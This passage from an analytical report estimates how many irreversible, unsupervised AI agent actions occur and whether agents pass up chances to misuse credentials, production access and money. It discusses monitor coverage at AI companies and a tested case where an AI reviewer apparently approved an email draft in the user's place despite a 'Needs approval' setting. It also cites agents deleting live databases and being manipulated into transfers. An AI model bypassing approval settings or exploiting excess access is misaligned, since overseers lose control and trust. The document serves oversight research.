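| Human-directed use on Sundays (*H*) | Autonomous use on Sundays (*A*) | Autonomous share, end of 2025 | Autonomous share, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5% | 14.3% | 42% | none |
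| 4% | 14.3% | 56% | 22% |
| 4% | 10% | 97% | 38% |

Card spending is a doubtful guide to *H* because cards also pay for subscriptions that renew on any day and for hotels and meals at weekends. Employees may well prompt AI models less on Sundays than they use company cards, in which case some of the 6.3% could be autonomous use.

The figure for *A* is even less certain. One of Kharazian's readers, writing as Foundation's Edge, pointed out that work arrives on weekdays. An agent that answered every customer's ticket without a person would still use most of its tokens from Monday to Friday, because that is when customers write. Nuro's overnight agents would be just as hard to detect if they ran only on weeknights. If autonomous and human-directed work had the same weekly pattern, *A* − *H* would be zero and the Sunday share would contain no information about *a*.

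Holidays explain little of the fall. Suppose three weeks of the 2025 quarter each had two working days as quiet as a weekend day. If the pattern were otherwise the same as in 2026, Sunday's share would rise to about 8.1% in those weeks, which would raise the quarter's average by about 0.4 percentage points. The total fall was 3.5 points. A change in who was using AI seems more likely to explain it. AI spending is so concentrated that a few start-ups whose engineers worked on Sundays could have raised the 2025 figure, and larger companies with ordinary office hours could have brought it down since.

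Sunday token use may have risen even though its share fell. It rose if total token use grew by more than 56% (9.8 / 6.3 = 1.56).

The timing of weekday use doesn't show that employees supervise it, because an agent started at ten on a Tuesday morning may finish while its user is in a meeting. The test does seem to rule out a large amount of business AI use that runs at a constant rate all week regardless of demand, which is the "software factory" Kharazian was looking for.

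### The same test on public code

Weekend data from public GitHub projects look very different. Amplifying compared the pull requests that carried an agent's mark on weekdays and at weekends between 11 May and 31 October 2026. Across six agents, the average weekend day had only 2.3% fewer than the average weekday. Applying the mixture formula to these figures, with the same 6.5% for human-directed work, shows how badly it can go wrong:

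| Agent | Weekend day compared with weekday | Share of the week on one weekend day | "Autonomous" share from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | +0.9% | 14.4% | 101% |
| Codex | −7.3% | 13.5% | 90% |
| Copilot's agent | −22% | 11.9% | 69% |
| All six agents | −2.3% | 14.1% | 97% |

These figures don't show that almost every marked pull request came from an agent working alone. Many people contribute to public projects in their free time, so their Sunday share is far above 6.5%. Amplifying treats the difference between agents as a sign of who uses them, with more business customers for Copilot and more individuals for Claude Code, which fits the data well. A dip of 2.3% is weak evidence for its other conclusion, that coding agents are "mostly a workday tool", especially since the counts for Claude Code, Codex and Cursor are estimates.

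The same agents could therefore look almost entirely supervised in Ramp's data and almost entirely autonomous on GitHub, even if people watched them equally closely.

### Checking afterwards

Review after the fact is easier to measure, at least for code. Amplifying looked at 120 pull requests from Cursor's background agents that developers merged between mid-July and mid-August 2026. A person other than the author had reviewed 40% of them on GitHub. The median merge took about 17 minutes without such a review and 11 hours with one. With only 120 pull requests, the true rate could be from about 31% to 49%. The 40% also excludes changes that a developer read and merged without leaving a formal review.

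Those 120 aren't typical of Cursor's output either. According to Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market*, only Cursor's background agents leave marks on pull requests, and commits made through its editor, which brings in most of its revenue, carried no mark until 2026.

Reading the code is not enough to show that an agent has a clean record, because a command that copies a password or emails a file leaves no trace in the finished change. Only a record of the agent's actions could reveal it. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 20% of developers said they log or audit those actions. Salerno and colleagues asked a looser question and found that 67% check the agent's reasoning, logs or sequence of steps. However, 42.1% of those asked about oversight said they cut such checks short because of time, fatigue or too much information.

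Foundation's Edge proposed recording, for a sample of sessions, who started each run and who acted on its output. A product maker could also measure the time between each tool call and the user's last keystroke, click or scroll in the agent's window, which needs no judgement by a model. All four calls in the supervised bug fix would come within a minute or so of the user's last action, while hundreds of calls in an overnight run would come hours after it. Any single cut-off would be arbitrary, so the company should publish the share of calls made more than one, ten and sixty minutes after the user's last action. A user who reads without touching anything would count as absent, so the result would be an upper limit on the unwatched share. Anthropic's 73%, by contrast, is an upper limit on human involvement.

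## Measuring access to credentials, production systems and money

An agent that runs unsupervised all night in an empty sandbox has no opportunity to gain power, however many tool calls it makes. Counts of actions therefore need to be paired with measures of the agent's access to real credentials, production systems and money. Most published figures measure proxies for that access, such as what a settings file allows, how many companies run agents, or how many payment tools exist.

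### Credentials within reach

"Access to a credential" can mean several things. *CreepScope* (2026), a paper on agents that keep permissions after they have finished with them, defines a permission by its tool, operation, resource and scope. Committing code to one project on one laptop is an example. At each step of a job, the paper separates what the task requires, what somebody explicitly granted, what the agent can reach through active credentials, and what it uses. In the bug fix, at the moment of the commit, the four might look like this:

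| Authority | On an ordinary laptop |
|---|---|
| Required | Add a commit to the project's history |
| Granted | Read and edit the project, run terminal commands |
| Within reach | All of that, plus anything the developer's saved logins open, such as a cloud account |
| Used | Add a commit to the project's history |

By this point the agent has finished testing but can still run any command. *CreepScope* counts authority like this, which the agent can still use but no remaining step requires. In the paper's simulation, the agent can reach exactly what somebody granted it. On a real laptop, however, a terminal command can read a saved key, and that key may open an account that nobody meant the agent to use.

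The restraint argument depends on the share of tool calls in which the agent had access to more than its task required. The company that runs the agent is best placed to measure this. For a random sample of calls, it could list the keys, tokens and saved logins the agent could read, check which still work, and record what each one gives access to.

Suppose an audit of 1,000 calls finds that the agent could reach a working credential in 700 of them, and one with more access than the task needed in 450. The agent used a credential in 30 calls, always for its task. It therefore had 450 opportunities for misuse and took none. If each were an independent trial, this result would rule out a misuse rate above 0.67% (3 / 450). Dividing by all 1,000 calls would give a limit of 0.3%, which is too low because it counts calls with no such opportunity. Dividing by the 30 uses would give 10%, which ignores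 the times the agent left a credential alone.

The services that accept the credentials can seldom do this count. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), which proposes a login method for agents, lists a common failure in which an agent uses a developer's login and the service cannot tell the agent's actions from the developer's. Companies can fix this for future records by giving each agent its own credential.

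Surveys tend to measure what agents can do. In *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026), a case study of eleven teams in a software organisation, 32 of 33 respondents to one questionnaire said their agent could edit files, run commands or open changes for review. According to the paper, the question does not separate what a tool can do from what the respondent used it for.

The permissions people grant also don't reliably show what they want an agent to have. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people to decide which personal data an imagined assistant could share. Participants often granted too much or too little. An unneeded permission in a log may therefore be the user's mistake, but if the agent decides not to use it, that still counts as passing up an opportunity.

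### Permissions in public settings files

Some coding agents read their settings from files stored with a project. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) notes that some of these files list the actions an agent may take without asking. Outsiders can therefore read these files in public projects to get a sample of the access agents have been granted.

In *Scanning the Harness*, Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,171 public GitHub repositories. They classed 2,660 as agent setups and the other 511 as collections of skills.

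| What the files allow without asking | Setups | Share of all setups | Share of setups with the relevant files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any terminal command, or broad use of a program that can run code | 67 | 2.5% | 12.6% |
| Broad use of tools while a skill is running | 101 | 3.8% | 5.1% |
| Either | 165 | 6.2% | not given |

These shares are far below the 24% to 48% of Claude Code's active command-line users who had in effect switched off approval for terminal commands. Both results can be right, because a file in a shared project sets rules for everyone who works on it, while developers can keep their own, looser rules in a personal file that the scan doesn't cover.

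The sample also isn't typical of public projects. Kapner and colleagues found repositories through GitHub topics, curated lists and plugin marketplaces, which favour projects that advertise their agent tools. They also dropped projects that contained only written instructions for an agent.

Interpreting a rule correctly requires knowing how the product applies it. The researchers first counted any rule that allowed the file-search command "find" with all its options as a broad grant, because "find" can launch other programs. But Claude Code still prompts for approval before running the forms of the command that launch programs or delete files. Correcting this removed 62 findings and took 16 setups out of the first row of the table. The team's separate checking program contained the same error as its scanner, so comparing the two had not revealed it.

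How long a permission lasts also matters, but the table gives short-lived and long-lived permissions the same weight. When a skill pre-approves a tool in Claude Code, the approval ends with the user's next message, while a rule in a settings file can stay in effect for months.

Kapner and colleagues measured the permissions that the files declare, and checked what the declarations mean against the products' documentation. They did not measure whether any running agent used the permissions. The 2.5% is therefore a share of published setups, and multiplying it by a number of tool calls would be a mistake.

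### How MCP servers check logins

Credentials can also be studied by looking at how MCP servers control access to their tools. Some servers let anyone use them. Others require a fixed key or token, which works until somebody cancels it. The third common method is OAuth, a standard that lets users log in to a service and approve another program's access without giving that program their password.

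*Agent Authenticator* cites a study of 5,205 open-source servers. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used search engines for internet-connected machines to find 28,715 candidates, then sent each one MCP's standard opening message and identified 7,973 live servers. *Exposed by Design* (2026) audited 414 servers open to the internet.

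| Sample | No login | Fixed key or token | OAuth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,205 open-source servers | 12% | 53% | 8.5% |
| 7,973 live remote servers | 40.6% | 29.0% | 30.5% |
| 414 audited servers | not given | not given | 8.2% |

The 12% is the share of open-source servers that don't require credentials, since 88% do. The OAuth shares differ almost fourfold, probably because the samples are different. Many open-source servers run on a developer's own machine, where pasting in a key is easiest. Servers with weak logins may also be easier for an outsider to audit, which would lower the OAuth share among the 414.

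A server without a login can still give an agent a lot of access. Zhou and colleagues checked a random sample of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations. But one was a company's internal customer database, which let anyone who connected, including an agent with no credential of its own, search more than 5,000 records containing names, phone numbers and addresses.

The 88% counts every server once, so it could be far from the share of actions taken with credentials within reach. In Stein's data, the top 1% of servers on NPM received 79% of the downloads. If tool calls followed the same pattern and none of those popular servers required a credential, only about 18% of calls would go to servers that did (21% × 88%). If all of them required one, the share would be 97%. Checking the login methods of the 13 most popular servers would narrow that range more than scanning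 another 5,000 servers.

Leaked credentials show that people keep working keys in files an agent can read. A survey cited in *Agent Authenticator* found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub, of which 2,117 (about 9%) were valid. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) found only nine GitHub tokens in 5,659 configurations on one registry. Developers submit those configurations as examples for publication, so they presumably check them more carefully than their own files. The GitHub count comes without a total number of files, so it can't be used to estimate what share of configuration files contain secrets.

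### Whether permission settings work

A permission setting affects what an agent can do only if the product enforces it. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested this in five commercial products in May and June 2026. For each one, they:

1. created a new account and set up the agent in a clean environment;
2. connected it to a test Gmail account or a local folder, where the product allowed that;
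3. gave it tasks it should have been able to do, such as drafting and sending an email;
4. repeated the tasks under each available setting;
5. withdrew the permission and checked whether the agent had really lost access.

| Product | Permission settings | What the testers found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude (chat) | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each action | It created an email draft without asking under "Needs approval" |
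| Claude Cowork | Access to chosen folders | Users could not withdraw access from a session that already had it |
| ChatGPT (chat) | Approval for every action that had a permission setting | They found no way to approve actions in advance |
| ChatGPT agent mode | None for its remote browser | It used Gmail without asking |
| Codex | Asks by default, with an optional automated reviewer | The reviewer applied to every tool in the session |

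In the clearest failure, Claude created an email draft even though Michael and Roesner had set draft creation to "Needs approval". The browser's log marked the call as not requiring approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times in June and July, and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. They conclude that an AI reviewer sometimes approved actions in the user's place without telling the user. Users could prevent this only by blocking the tool.

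The test shows that an analyst can't classify calls as approved by a person just because the setting required it. It doesn't show how often this happens with other actions or other users, and a draft does no harm until somebody sends it. In this case, the log marked the call as not requiring approval. Anthropic could count the calls marked this way in accounts where the setting was "Needs approval", and divide them by all calls made under that setting.

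In Cowork, new sessions started without the old permissions, but if a user reopened an earlier session, the agent could read or delete files in the folder again. An analyst who assumes that access ended with the task would miss those sessions when counting what the agent could access.

When ChatGPT's agent mode was tested, the browser gave the agent a second route to Gmail that the approval setting did not cover, the same problem as in the earlier Google Drive example. Someone who saw only a record of the Gmail permission would think a person had approved every use of the account.

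These products change quickly, and Michael and Roesner could observe them only from outside. Anyone preparing a count should repeat the test on the version in use, starting with the actions that matter most, such as sending, deleting and paying.

### What it means for an agent to be "in production"

For production systems, the most useful figures would be the share of tool calls that changed a live system and the share in which the agent could have changed one. Surveys of "agents in production" usually count agents that real users depend on, even if those agents can only read documents. They can miss a coding agent that a developer is just trying out, though it may be able to delete the company's main database.

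For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed the teams behind 20 deployed agents. The survey ran from July to October 2025. Of the systems respondents described, 86 were in production or in a pilot with users.

Of the 60 respondents who said how many steps their agent took before a person intervened, 68% said fewer than ten and 47% said fewer than five. With a sample that small, the 68% figure has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The respondents also came largely from events and professional networks around the University of California, Berkeley, so they may not represent agent builders in general.

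Each system counts once in the 68%, however busy it is. About 43% of the systems served hundreds of users a day, and 26% served between tens of thousands and more than a million. If the first group averaged 500 users a day and the second 50,000 (both figures are invented), the second group would have 98% of their combined users. The step limits on a few large systems would then matter far more than the 68%.

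"A person intervened" can also mean that a user replied. About 52% of the systems mainly served a company's own employees, 40% served outside customers, and 8% served other software. Pan and colleagues conclude that serving human users allows direct human oversight. That is reasonable for an employee checking a report, but a customer asking for a refund is not supervising the agent and may welcome an overpayment. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had agents that could work with nobody waiting for the answer, and some processed requests in hourly or overnight batches.

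The interviews give a better idea of access than the survey does, because the teams described how they restricted their agents:

| Arrangement | Access to production systems |
|---|---|
| The agent reads system data and writes bug reports for engineers | Can read but not change |
| The agent recommends a fix and an engineer carries it out | Changes happen only through a person |
| The agent works in a sandbox, and rule-based checks run before its work goes live | Changes arrive after automatic checks |
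| The agent uses a limited interface that hides the underlying system | Whatever the interface offers |
| The agent has the same access rights as its user | Whatever the user can change |

The first and last arrangements are both "agents in production", but one cannot change anything and the other may be able to change a great deal. Sixteen of the 20 teams had set out the sequence of tasks in advance. Only one let its agent explore freely, and that was in sandboxes. Retrieving confidential data was much more common, and 69% of surveyed systems did it.

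*Agentic AI in Industry* (2026) found caution at twelve companies similar to what Pan's teams described. On its scale of autonomy, the most advanced practice in production was level 1 at seven companies, level 2 at four and level 3 at one. None reported level 4 or 5. At level 2, agents did limited jobs such as reviewing code or analysing faults, and people, tests or other controls checked the results before they went further. Twelve companies are too few to estimate how common each level is across industry.

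*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) cites a survey by the software company Dynatrace in which humans verified 69% of agents' decisions and about half of agent projects were still pilots. Unless their companies log every decision, respondents could only have estimated the 69% figure. "Verified" could also include checks made after the agent had acted.

### Deployments and databases created by agents

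Hosting companies can count changes to infrastructure directly. Vercel says coding agents started more than half of the deployments on its platform as of September 2026. In a June press release, it said the share had risen from under 3% to more than half in six months. A deployment puts a version of a website or application online, so this share appears to measure production access.

However, Vercel creates a preview, a test version with its own web address, for every commit. Most previews never reach the public, and an agent that makes frequent commits creates many of them. If people made 100 changes to a site with two commits each, and agents made 50 changes with six commits each, agents would account for 300 of the 500 deployments, or 60%, but only a third of the changes. They would also account for only a third of public releases if each change were released once.

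The figure doesn't show who approved the releases either. Vercel promotes a process in which an agent writes code, checks a preview and ships to production "all without human intervention", but a developer may instead have looked at the preview and told the agent to deploy. Vercel says a human still approves the actions of its own agent, which investigates faults in live systems and proposes fixes.

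Databricks' *State of AI Agents* (2026) draws on records from the company's data platform. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), it reports that agents created 80% of new databases and 97% of testing and development environments. On Neon, a database service that Databricks bought in 2025, the agents' share of new databases rose from 0.1% to 80%.

Agents can create these databases in seconds and discard them after a test. A company might have one customer database that people set up years ago and 500 temporary ones that agents made this month. Agents would have created nearly all the company's databases without touching the customer database. Temporary things that are easy to create inflate counts of new things, so the share of production databases that agents can write to would be much more informative.

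A company can get a closer measure from its release records. In an invented example, a company's agents make a million tool calls in a month, and 2,000 of those calls start deployments. The records show that 200 of the deployments went to production, 20 of them without approval. Unapproved production releases are then 0.002% of tool calls. If 300,000 calls came from sessions with a working production login, agents had access to production in 30% of calls, which is 15,000 times the rate of unapproved releases in the same month.

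### What accidents can prove

Accidents show that some agents have access to production systems. The agents that deleted live databases in Stein's cases, for example, must have had write access to them. Michael and Roesner cite a press report that attackers used Meta's AI support bot to take over Instagram accounts, so the bot must have had at least some ability to change who controls an account.

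*Agent Authenticator* describes five incidents, chosen because they involved coding agents or developers' credentials, had public analyses and illustrated different kinds of failure. These examples can't be used to calculate an accident rate, which would require knowing how many similar incidents occurred and how many agents had the same access but caused no accident.

Accidents that people notice at once are also more likely to be publicised. A deleted database stops a service within minutes, but a copied password may leave no sign for months. For the restraint argument, accidents are therefore better evidence about the share of actions with access than about the chance that somebody notices misuse. They prove that this share is above zero. An analyst could also test a method on a well-documented accident. If the method classes the agent involved as having no production access, it is missing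 something.

### The growth of payment tools

An analyst measuring agents' access to money would want the number and value of payments that agents made with real funds, the share of those payments that nobody approved, and the share of tool calls in which an agent could have made a payment. Stein suggests that financial regulators also track agents' share of all transactions, whether their payments cluster in particular markets or at particular times, and whether many agents tend to do the same thing at once.

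Stein's own figures cover payment tools rather than payments. Stein counted public MCP servers with payment tools as part of a trial monitoring project with the UK government's financial authorities. The number rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, a 34-fold increase. Downloads also grew, and Stein noticed a trend toward tools for paying in cryptocurrency, where payments are harder to reverse and regulators have less oversight.

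The total number of public agent tools grew 36-fold over the same period, from about 4,900 to 177,000, so payment servers grew about as fast as agent tools overall. The growth in payment servers is evidence that many more agents could have been connected to payment systems, but not that developers had become more interested in payments than in other uses.

The count also depends on an AI model's labels, which human checkers agreed with 83% of the time. The 1,578 servers are about 8% of the 19,388 in the dataset. The model's false-alarm rate, meaning the share of servers without payment tools that it wrongly flagged, must have been below 17%, because a rate that high would have produced about 3,000 false alarms. Assuming a sensitivity of 83%, the correction used earlier for irreversible calls gives about 780 payment servers if the false-alarm rate is 5%, and about 1,700 if it is 1%. Such errors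 could explain the growth only if nearly all the servers flagged in 2026 were false alarms.

Tools for business management, finance and customer service made up 18% of published tools but only 4% of downloads, so developers seem to install them much less often than other tools. Developers who install a payment server may use it only with test money. Stein fairly describes the method as an early warning that helps regulators decide which companies to ask for interviews and usage data.

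Stein cites cases in which criminals manipulated agents into transferring cryptocurrency worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. These cases prove that some agents can move real money, but, like the cases of deleted databases, they don't show how common such access is.

### Checking a count of agent payments

Card networks, payment companies and shopping platforms hold the records needed for a proper count. Some payments in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to keep a steady value, are also visible to anyone on public blockchains. Whoever announces a total, an analyst should ask:

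1. Did an agent decide to pay, or did a person press the button after the agent filled the basket? A fixed program that pays the same bill every hour is not an agent at all.
2. Was the money real? Developers test payment software with pretend cards and with coins that have no value.
3. Did the money go anywhere? On a public blockchain, one person can control many accounts and send the same funds around in a circle.
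4. Does the total give both the number and the value of payments? A million payments of a tenth of a cent come to $1,000.

An invented example shows how much these questions can change a total. A payment service announces ten million agent payments in a month, worth $4 million. Six million of them, worth $3.3 million, passed back and forth among 30 accounts. Another 1.5 million, worth $100,000, came from developers testing their own services. That leaves 2.5 million payments worth $600,000, or 24 cents each on average. If fixed programs made a fifth of those, agents made the other two million.

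Even ten million payments a month would be few compared with the total number of tool calls. Copilot's agent made 3.4 billion calls a month in the United States. Two million payments would equal 0.06% of that, and ten million would equal 0.3%. Agents would have to make more than a million payments a day to reach 1%.

Browser agents made 127 to 150 million requests on DataDome's network in October. If 1.9% of them went to checkout and payment pages, which is HUMAN Security's figure, that would be 2.4 to 2.9 million requests, or less than 0.1% of Copilot's monthly calls. The number of purchases would be lower still, because one purchase can take several requests and many checkouts end without a payment.

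That estimate covers only the websites that one security company protects, and it misses agents that pay through a direct connection to a bank, exchange or payment company. It also measures how often agents use their access to money, not how often they have it. An agent working in a person's own browser may be able to pay with a saved card on every shopping site it visits, even if it never opens a checkout page. A browser maker could measure access by recording, for each action, whether the browser held a saved card or a logged-in payment account, and whether the site would have accepted it without asking the user for a code.

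## Combining the shares into one estimate

To get from a total number of tool calls to the number that matter, an analyst has to multiply figures from different companies, months and methods. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose one unit and one period. Tool calls in a calendar month work well, because Anthropic's shares are also shares of tool calls.
2. Take a low and a high volume instead of a single figure.
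3. Multiply by the share of calls that were consequential, the share of those that were real and not tests, and the share of those that nobody supervised.
4. Keep a low and a high value for every input, and combine them at the end.

If *N* is the number of calls and *q*, *r* and *u* are the three shares, the estimate is *N* × *q* × *r* × *u*. Each share has to describe only the calls left after the previous step. For example, *u* is the unsupervised share of real, consequential calls, which may be very different from the unsupervised share of all calls. Companies publish shares of all calls, and most mistakes come from using those figures as if they described only the remaining calls.

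### What a billion tool calls contains

The estimate starts with irreversible tool calls because they are the only consequential calls with a published share. Based on Anthropic's shares, a billion tool calls would include 8 million irreversible ones (0.8%). At least 270 million of the billion would have no visible human involvement, because the 73% with some involvement is an upper limit.

Anthropic did not publish how many calls were both irreversible and made with no person involved. For every 1,000 calls, eight were irreversible and 270 had no person involved. The 270 could include all eight or none of them, so the overlap is between 0 and 8 per 1,000 calls, or between 0 and 8 million per billion.

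If one share is *a* and the other is *b*, the overlap is at least *a* + *b* − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of the two. Statisticians call these limits the Fréchet bounds. A better figure for human involvement would barely help here, because the lower limit stays at zero unless more than 99.2% of all calls had no person involved.

The usual shortcut is to assume the two properties are independent, meaning irreversible calls are as likely as any others to have a person involved. That gives 8 million × 27%, or about 2.2 million.

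Independence is a poor guess because human involvement fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones, and irreversible calls are unlikely to be spread evenly between them. The overlap would be 2.6 million calls (8 million × 33%) if all the irreversible calls came from highly complex tasks, and about 1 million (8 million × 13%) if they all came from the simplest.

Product design could matter more than task difficulty. An agent that emails meeting reminders on a schedule makes irreversible calls with nobody present. Another agent may draft emails freely but ask before sending, so a person sees only its irreversible calls. Suppose half of the 8 million irreversible calls come from each type, and no person is involved in 90% of sends for the first type and 5% for the second. The overlap is then 3.8 million, and a different mix could put it almost anywhere between the limits.

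Tests complicate the overlap further because they often run without a person. Suppose five of the eight irreversible calls in the sample had nobody involved, and four of those five were security tests. Excluding the tests halves the number of irreversible calls, from eight to four, but reduces the number with nobody involved from five to one.

### The inputs

In the table below, "measured" means somebody counted the figure in records and published the method. "Self-reported" means a company published it about its own service and outsiders cannot check it. "Assumed" means the analyst has to choose a value.

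| Input | Low to high | High ÷ low | Status | Section |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot tool calls in the United States, per month at June's rate | 1.3 to 3.4 billion | 2.5 | Measured | "Counting tool calls from companies' own records" |
| Tokens on OpenRouter's agentic keys, October | 600 trillion | – | Self-reported | "Estimating actions from token totals" |
| Tokens per tool call on OpenRouter | 20,000 to 123,000 | 6 | Assumed, based on Copilot | "Estimating actions from token totals" |
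| Tool calls worldwide, October | 80 billion to 3 trillion | 38 | Assumed | "Estimating actions from token totals" |
| Irreversible share of calls (*q*) | 0.38% to 1.33%, published as 0.8% | 3.5 | Self-reported, with assumed classifier errors | "Sorting actions by what they could change" |
| Share of irreversible calls that were real (*r*) | 50% to 100% | 2 | Assumed | "Sorting actions by what they could change" |
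| Share of all calls with no person visibly involved | at least 27% | – | Self-reported | "Measuring how much runs without anyone watching" |
| Share of real, irreversible calls with no person involved (*u*) | 10% to 80% | 8 | Assumed | No published figure |

The Copilot count comes from Microsoft researchers, but they published enough detail for outsiders to check the arithmetic. The number of tokens per tool call comes from real logs, but applying it to OpenRouter is an assumption. Liu and colleagues found that average tokens per turn ranged from 23,000 to 1.1 million across five types of Copilot user, so a service with a different mix of users could have a very different average.

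The range for *u*, 10% to 80%, is a judgement. The low end would fit if most products ask before doing anything permanent, and the high end if scheduled and customer-service agents send most of the irreversible messages. Zero is possible in theory, but it would mean that no agent anywhere sends an email by itself.

### Carrying the uncertainty through

For OpenRouter in October, multiplying all the low values gives about 1 million real, irreversible calls with no person involved, and multiplying all the high values gives 320 million. Both results are unlikely, because every input would have to be wrong in the same direction.

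A more realistic range allows for errors that partly cancel. Half the natural logarithm of high ÷ low is 0.90 for tokens per call, 0.63 for *q*, 0.35 for *r* and 1.04 for *u*. The square root of the sum of the squares of these four numbers is 1.55, so the result could be too high or too low by a factor of e^1.55, or 4.7.

The middle of the range is the product of the inputs' geometric means, each of which is the square root of low × high. For OpenRouter, the middle is 17 million, and dividing and multiplying it by 4.7 gives a range of about 4 to 82 million. This method assumes that the errors are unrelated and that all the ranges are equally cautious.

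| Volume | Tool calls | Irreversible, at 0.8% | Irreversible with no person involved, if independent | Real, irreversible and with no person involved, with all uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any billion calls | 1 billion | 8 million | 2.2 million | 1.4 million (0.4 to 5 million) |
| Copilot in the United States, one month | 1.3 to 3.4 billion | 10 to 27 million | 2.8 to 7.3 million | 3 million (0.8 to 12 million) |
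| OpenRouter, October | 5 to 30 billion | 40 to 240 million | 11 to 65 million | 17 million (4 to 82 million) |
| Worldwide, October | 80 billion to 3 trillion | 640 million to 24 billion | 170 million to 6.5 billion | 700 million (80 million to 6 billion) |

The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some activity twice. The OpenRouter row is the best match for Anthropic's shares, since both describe API traffic from many customers. The Copilot row is probably too high, because only about half of Anthropic's sample was software work and developers can reverse most edits.

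The result for a billion calls is the easiest to apply to other totals. About one call in 700 was real, irreversible and had no person involved, with a plausible range from one in 200 to one in 2,500. Ten billion agent actions would therefore include roughly 4 to 50 million of this kind, most of them probably routine messages.

The restraint argument depends on a different *q*, the share of calls in which the agent could reach more than its task required. Nobody has published that share. If it were 45%, as in the invented credential audit, and excess access were independent of human involvement, 122 million of every billion calls would have excess access and no person involved, over fifty times the figure for irreversible calls. Without assuming independence, the number could be anywhere from 0 to 270 million.

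A higher share of calls with excess access would make the limits much tighter. If audits found excess access in 90% of calls, at least 170 million of the 270 million calls with no person involved would have it (90% + 27% − 100% = 17%). An analyst would then have little need to know the exact overlap. An audit of access may therefore help the restraint argument more than a better count of irreversible calls.

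Whichever share an analyst uses, an upper bound on how often agents seek power should be based on the number of sessions with at least one relevant call, because 1,000 emails from one session are closer to one trial than to 1,000 trials.

### Which input moves the result most

For OpenRouter, the largest source of uncertainty is *u*, the share of real, irreversible calls with no person involved. Measured by the squared logarithms, *u* accounts for 45% of the spread, tokens per call for 34%, the irreversible share for 16% and tests for 5%. For the worldwide estimate, volume accounts for 67% and *u* for 22%.

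The ranking depends on the assumed range for *u*. If an analyst could justify narrowing it to 20–50%, tokens per call would become the largest source of uncertainty for OpenRouter. But *u* would be the easiest unknown on the list to resolve, because Claude had already judged both irreversibility and human involvement for the same calls. Anthropic would only need to count how often the two labels occurred together.

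A sample with only about 8,000 irreversible calls would be enough to estimate the overlap to within about one percentage point, not counting classifier errors. Knowing *u* exactly would narrow the OpenRouter range from 4–82 million to about 5–55 million. The gain would be modest because the volume would still be uncertain.

### Winter shares and autumn volumes

Anthropic's shares are from late 2025 and early 2026, while the OpenRouter volume is from October 2026. In early February, OpenRouter's agentic keys used about half a trillion tokens a day, or 15 trillion a month. The October volume of 600 trillion is 40 times as much. Longer sessions may explain part of that growth, but even if tokens per call had risen 3.5-fold, agents would still have made about eleven times as many calls.

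The winter sample therefore provides little direct information about October. Suppose one October call in 40 came from work like that in the winter sample, with 0.8% of those calls irreversible, and the other 39 came from new work. If 2% of the new calls were irreversible, the overall share would be 1.97%. If 0.3% were, it would be 0.31%, so the overall share would depend almost entirely on the new work.

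There are reasons to expect a change. In Ramp's data, customer service took a much larger share of AI spending in October than in June, and service agents send messages that nobody can take back. Claude Code's auto mode, the default for many users since August, removes approvals but also blocks calls that a classifier flags as irreversible. In its study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with active coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025, and that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool.

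If the irreversible share rose to 1.2% and the share with no person involved rose from 27% to 40% (40% is an invented figure), the independence estimate would rise from 2.2 million to 4.8 million per billion calls. Auto mode could lower the irreversible share.

One way to handle this is to add another uncertain input, a factor between one half and two, to account for changes since the winter. This widens the OpenRouter range from 4–82 million to about 3–95 million. The change is small because the other inputs were already so uncertain. The added factor would matter much more in an estimate that treated 0.8% as exact.

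The alternative is to use the token volume from the same period as the shares. At 58,000 tokens per call, February's 15 trillion tokens come to about 260 million tool calls, of which about 2 million would be irreversible. This estimate covers only a small part of the year's activity, however. Analysts who want a figure for late 2026 should use the October volume and give a range that allows for changes in the shares.

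### Agents inside AI companies

The Copilot logs and OpenRouter's totals leave out the agents that AI companies run for themselves. The estimate of worldwide use may include some of them, since the OpenRouter executive's 1% share refers to "all global inference". These agents are especially relevant to the restraint argument because they can work on the systems that train and run AI models.

About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. That month, Anthropic's automated monitor checked more than a billion decisions by the company's agents before they could carry them out, and blocked one in 47,000, or about 21,000.

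A "decision" may not be exactly a tool call, but the two happen at similar rates. A billion decisions by 30,000 agents over 31 days is about one per agent every 80 seconds. Copilot's average turn lasts 396 seconds and has 7.6 tool calls, or one every 52 seconds. If the two units are the same, one company's internal agents took nearly a third as many actions in a month as Copilot's agent did across the United States.

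People saw very little of this. A second system checks transcripts afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for more automated review. It sends about 50 a week to people, or around 220 a month. A clean record for these agents would therefore depend almost entirely on how well the automated monitors recognise an attempt. The number of blocks may differ from the number of attempts, because some blocks will be false alarms and the monitor may miss real attempts.

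Employees also seem to supervise their agents less closely as they gain confidence. Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's staff went from intervening 5.4 times per Claude Code session to 3.3 times, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October, valued at public API prices, up 62% from September. At the 90th percentile, the figure was $23,000. If a tool call cost ten cents on average (an invented price), the median researcher's agents would make 24,000 calls a day, or one every 1.2 seconds of an eight-hour day, which is too fast for anyone to follow in real time. The tasks OpenAI tested also included launching and monitoring training runs, so some of this work involves systems that are very important to the company.

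### Training, tests and models people run themselves

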